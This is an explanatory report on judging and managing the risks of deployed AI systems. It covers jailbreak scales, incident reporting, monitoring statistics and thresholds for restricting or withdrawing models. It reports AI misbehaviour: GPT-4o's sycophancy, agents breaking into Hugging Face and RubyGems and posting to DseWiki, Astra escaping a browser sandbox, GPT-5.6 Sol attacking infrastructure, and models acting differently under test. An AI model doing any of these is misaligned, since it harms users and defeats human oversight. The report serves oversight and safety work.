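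The errors are worst when more probable hazards do less damage. Suppose that probability and damage always add up to 0.75. Any hazard with one value above 0.5 then has the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.125, yet it is rated medium. Any hazard with both values between 0.25 and 0.5 has an expected loss of more than 0.125, yet it is rated low. The matrix therefore ranks every hazard in the first group above every hazard in the second, when the order should be reversed. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless", since a decision-maker would do better to toss a coin.

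Jailbreaks could easily show the same pattern. Developers are likely to fix the most dangerous ones first, and people who find a powerful technique have reasons to keep it quiet, so the jailbreaks that stay public and easy to use may be the mild ones. If so, a scheme that combines severity and likelihood would be used in the conditions where Cox's errors are most common. Finer bands would help only if assessors could tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, which they usually cannot do for jailbreaks.

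### Whether a rough scale beats none

Defenders of such scores accept much of this. They argue that officials and companies will make decisions about dangerous systems anyway, and will improvise if they have no scale. CNAS cites the suspension of Fable 5, when the government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak in very different terms and had no agreed way to determine its severity. Resilient Cyber says that incompatible rating schemes wasted effort and led to inconsistent priorities before CVSS became a common standard, and expects the same if every AI developer keeps its own scheme.

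Parole researchers found that crude tallies ranked people almost as well as weighted ones. The psychologist Robyn Dawes generalised the point in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which showed that adding up standardised predictors with equal weights often forecast outcomes better than experts did. Faulty arithmetic doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking, as long as the items are relevant and each one raises or lowers the score in the right direction.

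That support is limited. Dawes could tell which items were relevant by comparing his sums with outcomes such as students' later grades, but nobody can yet do this for the CJS scale or the Forum's framework. Decisions to withdraw a system also usually concern a few extreme cases near the top of the scale, where misjudging a single axis matters more than average performance across hundreds of ordinary cases.

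Evidence from CVSS casts doubt on the claim that a shared scale produces shared judgements. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 experienced users of CVSS, a mature standard with detailed instructions, and found that they disagreed about how to grade several common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Anthropic has published worked examples for the CJS scale but no comparable test of whether independent assessors agree.

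The defenders still have the stronger argument when assessors use the scale to start a discussion. If two assessors give the same jailbreak a 1 and a 4 for capability gain, they know what they disagree about and can test other models to find out who is right. If one official calls the jailbreak "narrow" and another calls it "dangerous", they have no comparable way to settle the disagreement. The four separate grades are more useful for this purpose than their total, and publishing them with the level has no drawback.

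The argument is much weaker when a total score triggers a restriction automatically, because an arbitrary choice of labels or cut-offs can then determine whether thousands of people lose access to a system. It also matters who maintains the framework and who assigns the grades. Resilient Cyber warns that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as a vulnerability score run by software vendors, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to maintain it. That would not remove the doubts if developers still graded their own jailbreaks, because most of the discretion is in assigning the grades.

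## Evidence collected after deployment

New evidence keeps arriving once people are using a system, so an assessor has to revise its risk score. Sometimes the assessor regrades an item, for example when a confidential jailbreak leaks and becomes easy to find. If the score is a probability of harm, the assessor can also update it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of harm by how many times as likely the new evidence is for a harmful system as for a harmless one.

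In the invented population of 1,000 systems, a flag from the instrument raised the probability of serious harm from 2% to 14% (odds of 8 to 49). Suppose that 30% of harmful systems and 10% of harmless ones attract a credible incident report in their first month of use. A report then triples the odds, raising the probability of harm to about 33%. A month without a report lowers it only to about 11%, because 70% of harmful systems would also have no report. If two people report the same event and the assessor treats the reports as independent, the estimate rises to about 60%, so a duplicate alone can push a system over a threshold. Nobody has measured these rates for AI systems, and assessors can usually judge the direction of an update better than its size.

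### What tests before release leave open

Suppose a developer runs a system 3,000 times before release and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

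At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 means up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test runs without a failure, which equals three days of real use.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Testers choose the prompts, while users hold long conversations, upload unexpected files and try repeatedly to get past the safeguards. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and running more of the same tests does not correct for these differences.

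Random samples of real use give a tighter bound. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and find no failure in 30 days, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 1 in 30,000, or about 330 failures a day at the same volume. This works only if reviewers can recognise a failure when they read one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing can also miss a failure because nobody is measuring it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the failure.

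The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

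Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations used for deployment tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

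The warnings came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

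The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the reversal, including reports that the model supported outright delusions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, even a few days of exposure was considerable.

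The A/B test was a weak check because user ratings had influenced both the training and the test. A model trained to win approval will tend to win approval in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely, but not the quality of the answers. The testers' unease was like Meehl's broken leg, a relevant fact that no item covered. But this is one case in which the testers were right, and it doesn't show how often similar unease is unfounded.

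OpenAI has since promised to block launches when proxy measurements or qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It does not describe any preset threshold for the reversal, which seems to have been a judgement made over a weekend.

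### Sources of evidence and their faults

Complaints exposed the GPT-4o problem quickly because users could see the harm. They are less likely to expose harms such as cyberattacks, because an attacker who gets help from a model has no reason to complain and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Reporting channels are also often poor. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying Google's in-product form, which lets a user label an answer as unsafe but sends no acknowledgement and has no place to explain a jailbreak method.

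The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs several reporting channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the office's public complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and does not cover breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that build on such a model can complain about those breaches through another channel. A whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider.

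Jailbreak submissions come from more skilled observers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to submit them. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers must join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer then grades their findings by a rubric they cannot see. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement and allows researchers to report the same technique to other developers. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

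Both authors have submitted findings to developers and want the reporting system changed, so they are not neutral, but the faults they describe matter for any risk score. If researchers cannot share a finding, a regulator cannot tell whether two developers have received the same jailbreak. The number of submissions also depends on how many people are looking and what they earn for it. A developer with no channel for submissions will receive very few, so its AI systems may look safer.

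Logs can show how much people use a system, which complaints and submissions cannot. But they usually record only the system's output, so they can show that a model wrote an exploit but not whether anyone used it. Sometimes the useful logs belong to someone other than the developer. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. A regulator could record this as one incident or as thousands. Outsiders cannot turn the count into a rate without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran in those weeks.

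Auditors choose their own sample and know its size, so they can estimate a rate with a margin of error. But an audit covers only one version at one date, and developers change their models often. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. European authorities have started to collect such evidence. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026, covered external evaluations and monitoring after release.

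Raw counts of reports can mislead even when every report is true. If one system has 40 reports and another has 10, but the first has 100 times as many users, the second has 25 times as many reports per user. Counts also rise when press coverage prompts people to report, and some groups report harm less readily than others. After a withdrawal the reports stop, so they cannot show whether it was necessary.

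### Serious-incident duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some AI providers to report serious incidents, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of several harms, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are mainly the most capable models. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The deadlines in the table come from the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, and the start dates come from *Article 113* and *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

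| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
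| Start date | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act. According to its text on EUR-Lex, it keeps the start date for Article 73 but postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 therefore seems likely to have little practical effect before those dates. Even afterwards, most systems already on the market will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly.

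Once it takes effect, Article 73 will require providers to investigate each incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This matters because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

For now, Article 55 is the more important duty, and three cases from 2026 show that it works unevenly. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a report about DseWiki, but would not say when it had arrived. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI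 had filed no formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a repository of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The absence of reports about a system may therefore mean that it had no incidents, or that its developer set a higher threshold for reporting them.

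Developers also have reasons not to report incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that reports under Article 73 often lead to further action by the authorities, who must take appropriate measures within seven days and can order a withdrawal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who fear that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. If a risk score simply counts reports, the most candid developer may get the worst score. An assessor can reduce this problem by recording who discovered each incident and giving more weight to incidents that outsiders found and the developer had not disclosed.

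### How drug regulators screen reports

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Drug regulators have long looked for such patterns in reports of suspected side effects. Like AI incident reports, these reports leave out uneventful use, so they do not show how many people took a drug without trouble. Regulators commonly address this by comparing reports with other reports.

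The table gives invented figures for a drug, X, and a database of reports on all drugs.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 29,400 | 30,000 |

Liver injury makes up 6% of reports for drug X (12 of 200) and 2% of reports for all other drugs (600 of 30,000). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6% divided by 2%, which is 3.

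Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out the method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* and proposed three conditions for a signal that deserves attention: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from those expected if liver injury were equally common in reports on every drug, and 4 is slightly above the value needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Drug X has a chi-squared value of about 16, and it meets all three conditions. When they applied the conditions to 15 new drugs in the British database, 70% of the 481 signals were known side effects, and 17% needed further evaluation.

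A signal prompts further investigation rather than withdrawal, because the PRR does not measure risk. Suppose drug X also prompts 400 reports of nausea. Liver injury now makes up 12 of 600 reports, or 2%, and the PRR falls from 3 to about 1, even though just as many people have injured livers. Publicity can raise the PRR if it leads doctors to report more cases of liver injury with drug X without changing their other reports.

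An AI regulator would find it hard to use this method. It would need a large pool of reports on many different systems, but a few products dominate the market and could supply most of the reports. It would also need common categories of harm, the exact model version in each report, and a way to find duplicates. Standard forms would help with some of this. The Commission published one for Article 55 in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *L'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, and it has drafted another for Article 73. Even with these forms, the regulator would still have to decide whether to count DseWiki as one event or 3,103.

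The PRR also cannot detect a harm that makes up the same share of reports on every system, because the ratio is then 1. Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against other available models has a similar problem, because a weakness they all share looks harmless. A developer with good logs can do better by dividing failures by actual use and comparing the rate from one version to the next.

### When to raise an alarm

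Reviewers who check random samples of logged conversations can estimate a failure rate directly, but they then have to decide when a rise in the rate is large enough to act on. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if they test once. But a monitoring team tests every day, and each time random variation could cause a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five tests of accumulating data and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

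The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to evaluate data as they arrive. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, *p*₀, an unacceptable one, *p*₁, a false alarm rate, *α*, and a rate of missed problems, *β*. After each observation, the test calculates how many times more likely the data so far are under *p*₁ than under *p*₀. It raises an alarm if this ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α* and clears the system if the ratio falls to *β*/(1 − *α*).

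Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the unacceptable rate is 3 in 1,000, *α* is 1% and *β* is 10%. On a log scale, each failure adds ln 3 (about 1.1) to the running total, and each clean response subtracts about 0.002. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln 90 (about 4.5). Five failures within the first 500 responses trigger the alarm, as do six within the first 1,049. With no failures, the test clears the system after 1,144 responses.

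Wald's test suits a single decision, such as whether to accept a batch of goods. A deployed system may work well for months and then deteriorate after an update. If the test has already cleared the system, it has stopped and won't detect the change. If the team has kept adding to the total anyway, months of clean responses will have pushed the total far below zero, and it will take many failures to bring it back up.

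E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for industrial inspection in 1954. It solves this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. With the same steps and an alarm at 4.5, it would detect a rise to 3 in 1,000 after about 3,000 reviewed responses on average, or one day's work for the reviewers in the earlier example. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers specify how often they will accept one. Here, an acceptable system would set off a false alarm roughly every 150,000 responses, or every seven weeks. Raising the alarm level to 6.8 would make false alarms about ten times rarer and delay detection by a little over half a day.

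Both methods need more knowledge than developers usually have. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that Wald's test requires knowing the relevant probability distributions, which are unknown for a deployed model. They instead use anytime-valid bounds, which hold at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. A team can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

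Their test also ignores harmless changes. For example, the questions people ask a medical system change during flu season, but its answers may remain just as accurate. The user chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate. The test calculates an upper bound on the loss before release and a lower bound on the average loss since release, and raises an alarm only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

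For example, suppose a customer-service assistant made errors in 5% of 10,000 labelled cases before release, and the operator will tolerate a rise of two percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, adds 1.4 points to the 5% to give an upper bound on the pre-release error rate that has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. With the two tolerated points added, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the current error rate passes 8.4%. Reviewers check 1,000 random conversations a week, and after each week the error rate across all conversations checked so far is 12%. To keep the chance of a false alarm from the lower bound within 2.5% across all weeks together, the operator divides that 2.5% between the weeks, giving week *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the monitoring lasts.

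| Week | Conversations reviewed so far | Observed error rate | Margin | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12% | 4.7 points | 7.3% | No |
| 2 | 2,000 | 12% | 3.7 points | 8.3% | No |
| 3 | 3,000 | 12% | 3.2 points | 8.8% | Yes |

A single test after 3,000 conversations would have had a margin of 2.5 points, so being able to check every week widens the margin by 0.7 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary. Such bounds are essential for rare failures, because a margin of three points is useless when the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000.

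An average over the whole period since release also responds slowly to a late change. If the assistant's error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, its average takes another 25 days to reach 7%, even with perfect measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and act on the first alarm. As with CUSUM, the designer then has to specify an acceptable time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method and shows that its expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

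Labelling takes the most work, because someone has to establish whether each sampled answer was wrong or harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce this work by having another model label most of the sample and using a small number of true labels to correct its errors. Suppose an AI judge marks 8% of 100,000 conversations as harmful. In a separate random sample of 1,000, the judge marks 7% as harmful and human reviewers mark 5%. The judge overcounts by two points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

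The correction works no matter how poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues that can work without true labels but requires assumptions about the labelling model's error rates. In tests that included monitoring a language model, Zhang and colleagues' method detected harmful changes sooner and more accurately than the earlier methods.

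These guarantees limit false alarms, but the test can still miss harmful changes. They also require random samples, so they don't cover complaints or jailbreak submissions, which come from people who chose to report. Because each observation's loss has an upper limit, one catastrophic failure among millions of harmless answers barely changes the average. For such harms, one confirmed incident should be enough to reopen the assessment.

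The choice of loss matters more than the statistical method. If OpenAI had monitored thumbs-down ratings with an anytime-valid test in April 2025, it might well have seen no cause for alarm, since users in the A/B test had liked the update. To track sycophancy itself, OpenAI would have had to define it and have human or automated reviewers apply that definition to a sample of conversations.

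## Setting thresholds for restriction, modification and withdrawal

A monitoring alarm shows that something has changed, but the operator still has to decide whether the risk justifies taking a useful system away from its users. The decision depends on how likely harm is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the operator can only leave a system in service or withdraw it, and let *p* be the probability that the system will cause serious harm if it stays. Withdrawing a harmless system has a cost, C_FP, which includes lost revenue and the trouble for people who rely on the system. Leaving a harmful system in service has a cost, C_FN. The average cost of withdrawing is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the average cost of leaving the system in service is *p* × C_FN. Withdrawal is therefore the better choice when

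*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a harm is as bad as wrongly withdrawing a system, the threshold for withdrawal is a 50% risk of harm. If missing a harm is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. On average, 49 of every 50 systems withdrawn at exactly 2% risk would have been harmless. The rule allows this because missing the one harm would have been as bad as all 49 wrongful withdrawals.

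The ratio also determines which cut-off suits the invented population of 1,000 systems, 20 of them harmful. The table shows the weighted total of errors for three different weights for a missed harm, with each wrong withdrawal given a weight of 1.

| Threshold | Wrong withdrawals | Missed harms | Cost if a missed harm counts 10 | Cost if it counts 49 | Cost if it counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
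| Lower | 294 | 1 | 304 | 343 | 394 |
| Original | 98 | 4 | 138 | 294 | 498 |
| Higher | 10 | 10 | 110 | 500 | 1,010 |

The original threshold produces the smallest total loss of the three whenever a missed harm is between about 15 and 65 times as bad as a wrong withdrawal. Officials who disagree about the exact ratio may therefore still agree on the threshold. At a ratio of 49, leaving all 1,000 systems in service and withdrawing all of them would each produce a loss equal to 980 wrong withdrawals. The instrument reduces that loss by 70%, even though it is wrong about six of every seven systems it flags.

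If a badly calibrated instrument reports double the true risk, the 2% threshold takes effect at a true risk of 1%, as though a missed harm were 99 times as bad as a wrong withdrawal. A jailbreak level such as CJS-4 isn't a probability, so officials can't use the rule to decide whether to withdraw a system at that level. They can still use it to work out how a decision weighs the two errors. For example, an official who would withdraw a system at a 10% risk, but no lower, is treating a missed harm as nine times as bad as a wrong withdrawal.

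### Adding restriction and modification

Most operators have more than two options. Suppose that serious harm would cause a loss of 100 units and has probability *p* if the system is left alone. Restricting the system causes a loss of 2 units and removes 80% of the risk, while withdrawing it causes a loss of 6 units and removes all of the risk. The operator incurs the loss from acting whether or not the system would have caused harm. The expected loss is then 100*p* for leaving the system alone, 2 + 20*p* for restricting it and 6 for withdrawing it.

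| Probability of harm | Leave | Restrict | Withdraw | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 6 | Leave |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 6 | Restrict |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 6 | Restrict |
| 30% | 30 | 8 | 6 | Withdraw |

Restriction becomes worthwhile at a 2.5% probability of harm, where 100*p* equals 2 + 20*p*, and withdrawal becomes better than restriction at 20%, where 2 + 20*p* equals 6. Without the option to restrict, the operator would withdraw the system at 6%. Having that option therefore lowers the probability at which the operator first acts and raises the probability at which it withdraws the system. The flagged systems in the earlier example had a 14% probability of harm, so the operator would restrict them. One credible incident report in the first month raised that probability to about 33%, which is enough for withdrawal.

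These thresholds depend on how much risk the restriction removes. If it removes only half, it is the best choice only between 4% and 8%. If it removes a third or less, it is never the best choice. In general, restriction is worth considering only when the share of risk it removes is larger than its cost divided by the cost of withdrawal, which here is 2/6. An operator who overestimates how much risk a restriction removes will keep a dangerous system in service too long.

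The same calculation can include modification. Suppose a repair costs 3 and removes 90% of the risk. Restriction is then best from 2.5% to 10%, modification from 10% to 30%, and withdrawal above 30%. But repairs take time, and until one is ready the operator has to choose among the other options or find a stopgap, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's system prompt.

Preparation also changes the thresholds. If users have a backup that reduces the loss caused by withdrawal from 6 to 3, withdrawal becomes the best choice at 5% instead of 20%.

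The thresholds also depend on whose losses are counted. A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a system, but much of the harm from leaving it in service may fall on other people. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, or 10 units, but all the losses from restricting or withdrawing the system. It would restrict the system only if the probability of harm were above 25%, and would never withdraw it, even if harm were certain. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the thresholds, or at least to check them.

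### When a withdrawn system may return

An operator that withdraws a system when its estimated risk exceeds 20% can set a lower threshold for letting it return under restriction. This prevents a system near 20% from repeatedly going in and out of service as the estimate fluctuates, which would happen if it could return as soon as the estimate fell below 20%. The table follows one invented system for ten weeks under both rules.

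| Week | Estimated risk | Single threshold at 20% | Withdraw above 20%, return below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 2 | 22% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 3 | 18% | Restricted | Withdrawn |
| 4 | 21% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 5 | 17% | Restricted | Withdrawn |
| 6 | 23% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 7 | 16% | Restricted | Withdrawn |
| 8 | 13% | Restricted | Withdrawn |
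| 9 | 9% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 10 | 8% | Restricted | Restricted |

With the single threshold, the system changes status six times and is out of service for three weeks. With the lower threshold for return, it changes status twice but is out for seven weeks. If the costs in the earlier example are weekly, the four extra weeks of withdrawal cost 3.2 units more than restriction would have. The lower threshold avoids four changes of status, so it is worth having if each change costs users and staff more than 0.8 units. Each change probably does cost more than that for a product built into other companies' software, since every change can break something.

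A withdrawn system also produces no new evidence from ordinary use, so its estimated risk may stay above the threshold for return. The operator can repair and retest the system, or return it to a few users and review a large sample of their conversations. Without such a step, a harmless system withdrawn by mistake could stay out of service indefinitely.

### The available corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of action a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release.

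| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking particular people or groups, or admitting only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Capping prompts, calls to other software, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filtering outputs, shortening the model's working memory, ending customers' ability to retrain it, training out a dangerous capability |
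| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications, cutting off web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, cutting power to its servers, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves |

Most of these are restrictions, but training out a capability modifies the model, and shutdown is withdrawal. A developer can combine them, for example by keeping a system running for emergency services while cutting off everyone else. These measures depend on the developer controlling access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models because a developer can't enforce most restrictions once other people have copies.

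O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown. This agrees with the three-action calculation, although they argue from practical experience in cybersecurity. Staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, and an unnecessary shutdown can break customers' products or, in some industries, even kill people. The harm from a shutdown grows as more people depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. To limit this harm, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on backups with safety-critical customers in advance and to write the right to make corrections into contracts.

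O'Brien and colleagues also discuss who should be able to act, and how fast. Automatic triggers suit harms that happen too quickly for people to intervene, but people are needed for dangers that no trigger anticipates. In one hypothetical case, a model starts giving unrelated answers to 15% of requests. This exceeds a preset limit of 3% unsatisfactory answers, which triggers a cutoff for all but a few essential users. The security team then finds signs of hacking and shuts the model down at five in the morning without waking the chief executive, as its plan allows. For a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for return, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders.

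*AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, calls for organisations to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Under the framework, organisations should also document their risk tolerances, plan for appeals and overrides, and retire systems safely. The framework is voluntary, NIST is revising it, and each organisation decides when deactivation is necessary.

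### Developers' own thresholds

The main thresholds AI developers have published concern capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies define capability levels that call for new safeguards, nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions mostly apply before release, so they offer little guidance on withdrawing a system that people already use.

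OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows what can happen when a model crosses such a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before deploying it. For a model with "Critical" capability, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity.

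On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

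OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has deployed broadly. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The Critical threshold led to delays, stronger safeguards and a restriction, but did not prevent release.

Whether this was reasonable depends on the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% have to get past classifiers and monitoring before they can cause harm. In another test, the models had a chance to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not give a probability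 of harm or say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close Astra came to being held back.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI is in effect accepting many small errors to avoid a few very large ones, as the cost rule recommends when a missed harm is much worse than a false positive, although it has not published either cost.

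Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral pledge. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds but separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, though it makes some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

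Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the careless developers set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. The argument has some force for training new models, where a company that pauses can lose influence. It is weaker for withdrawing a system that is already causing harm, because a competitor's system does not undo that harm. Any company could also use the argument to justify not acting by pointing to the others.

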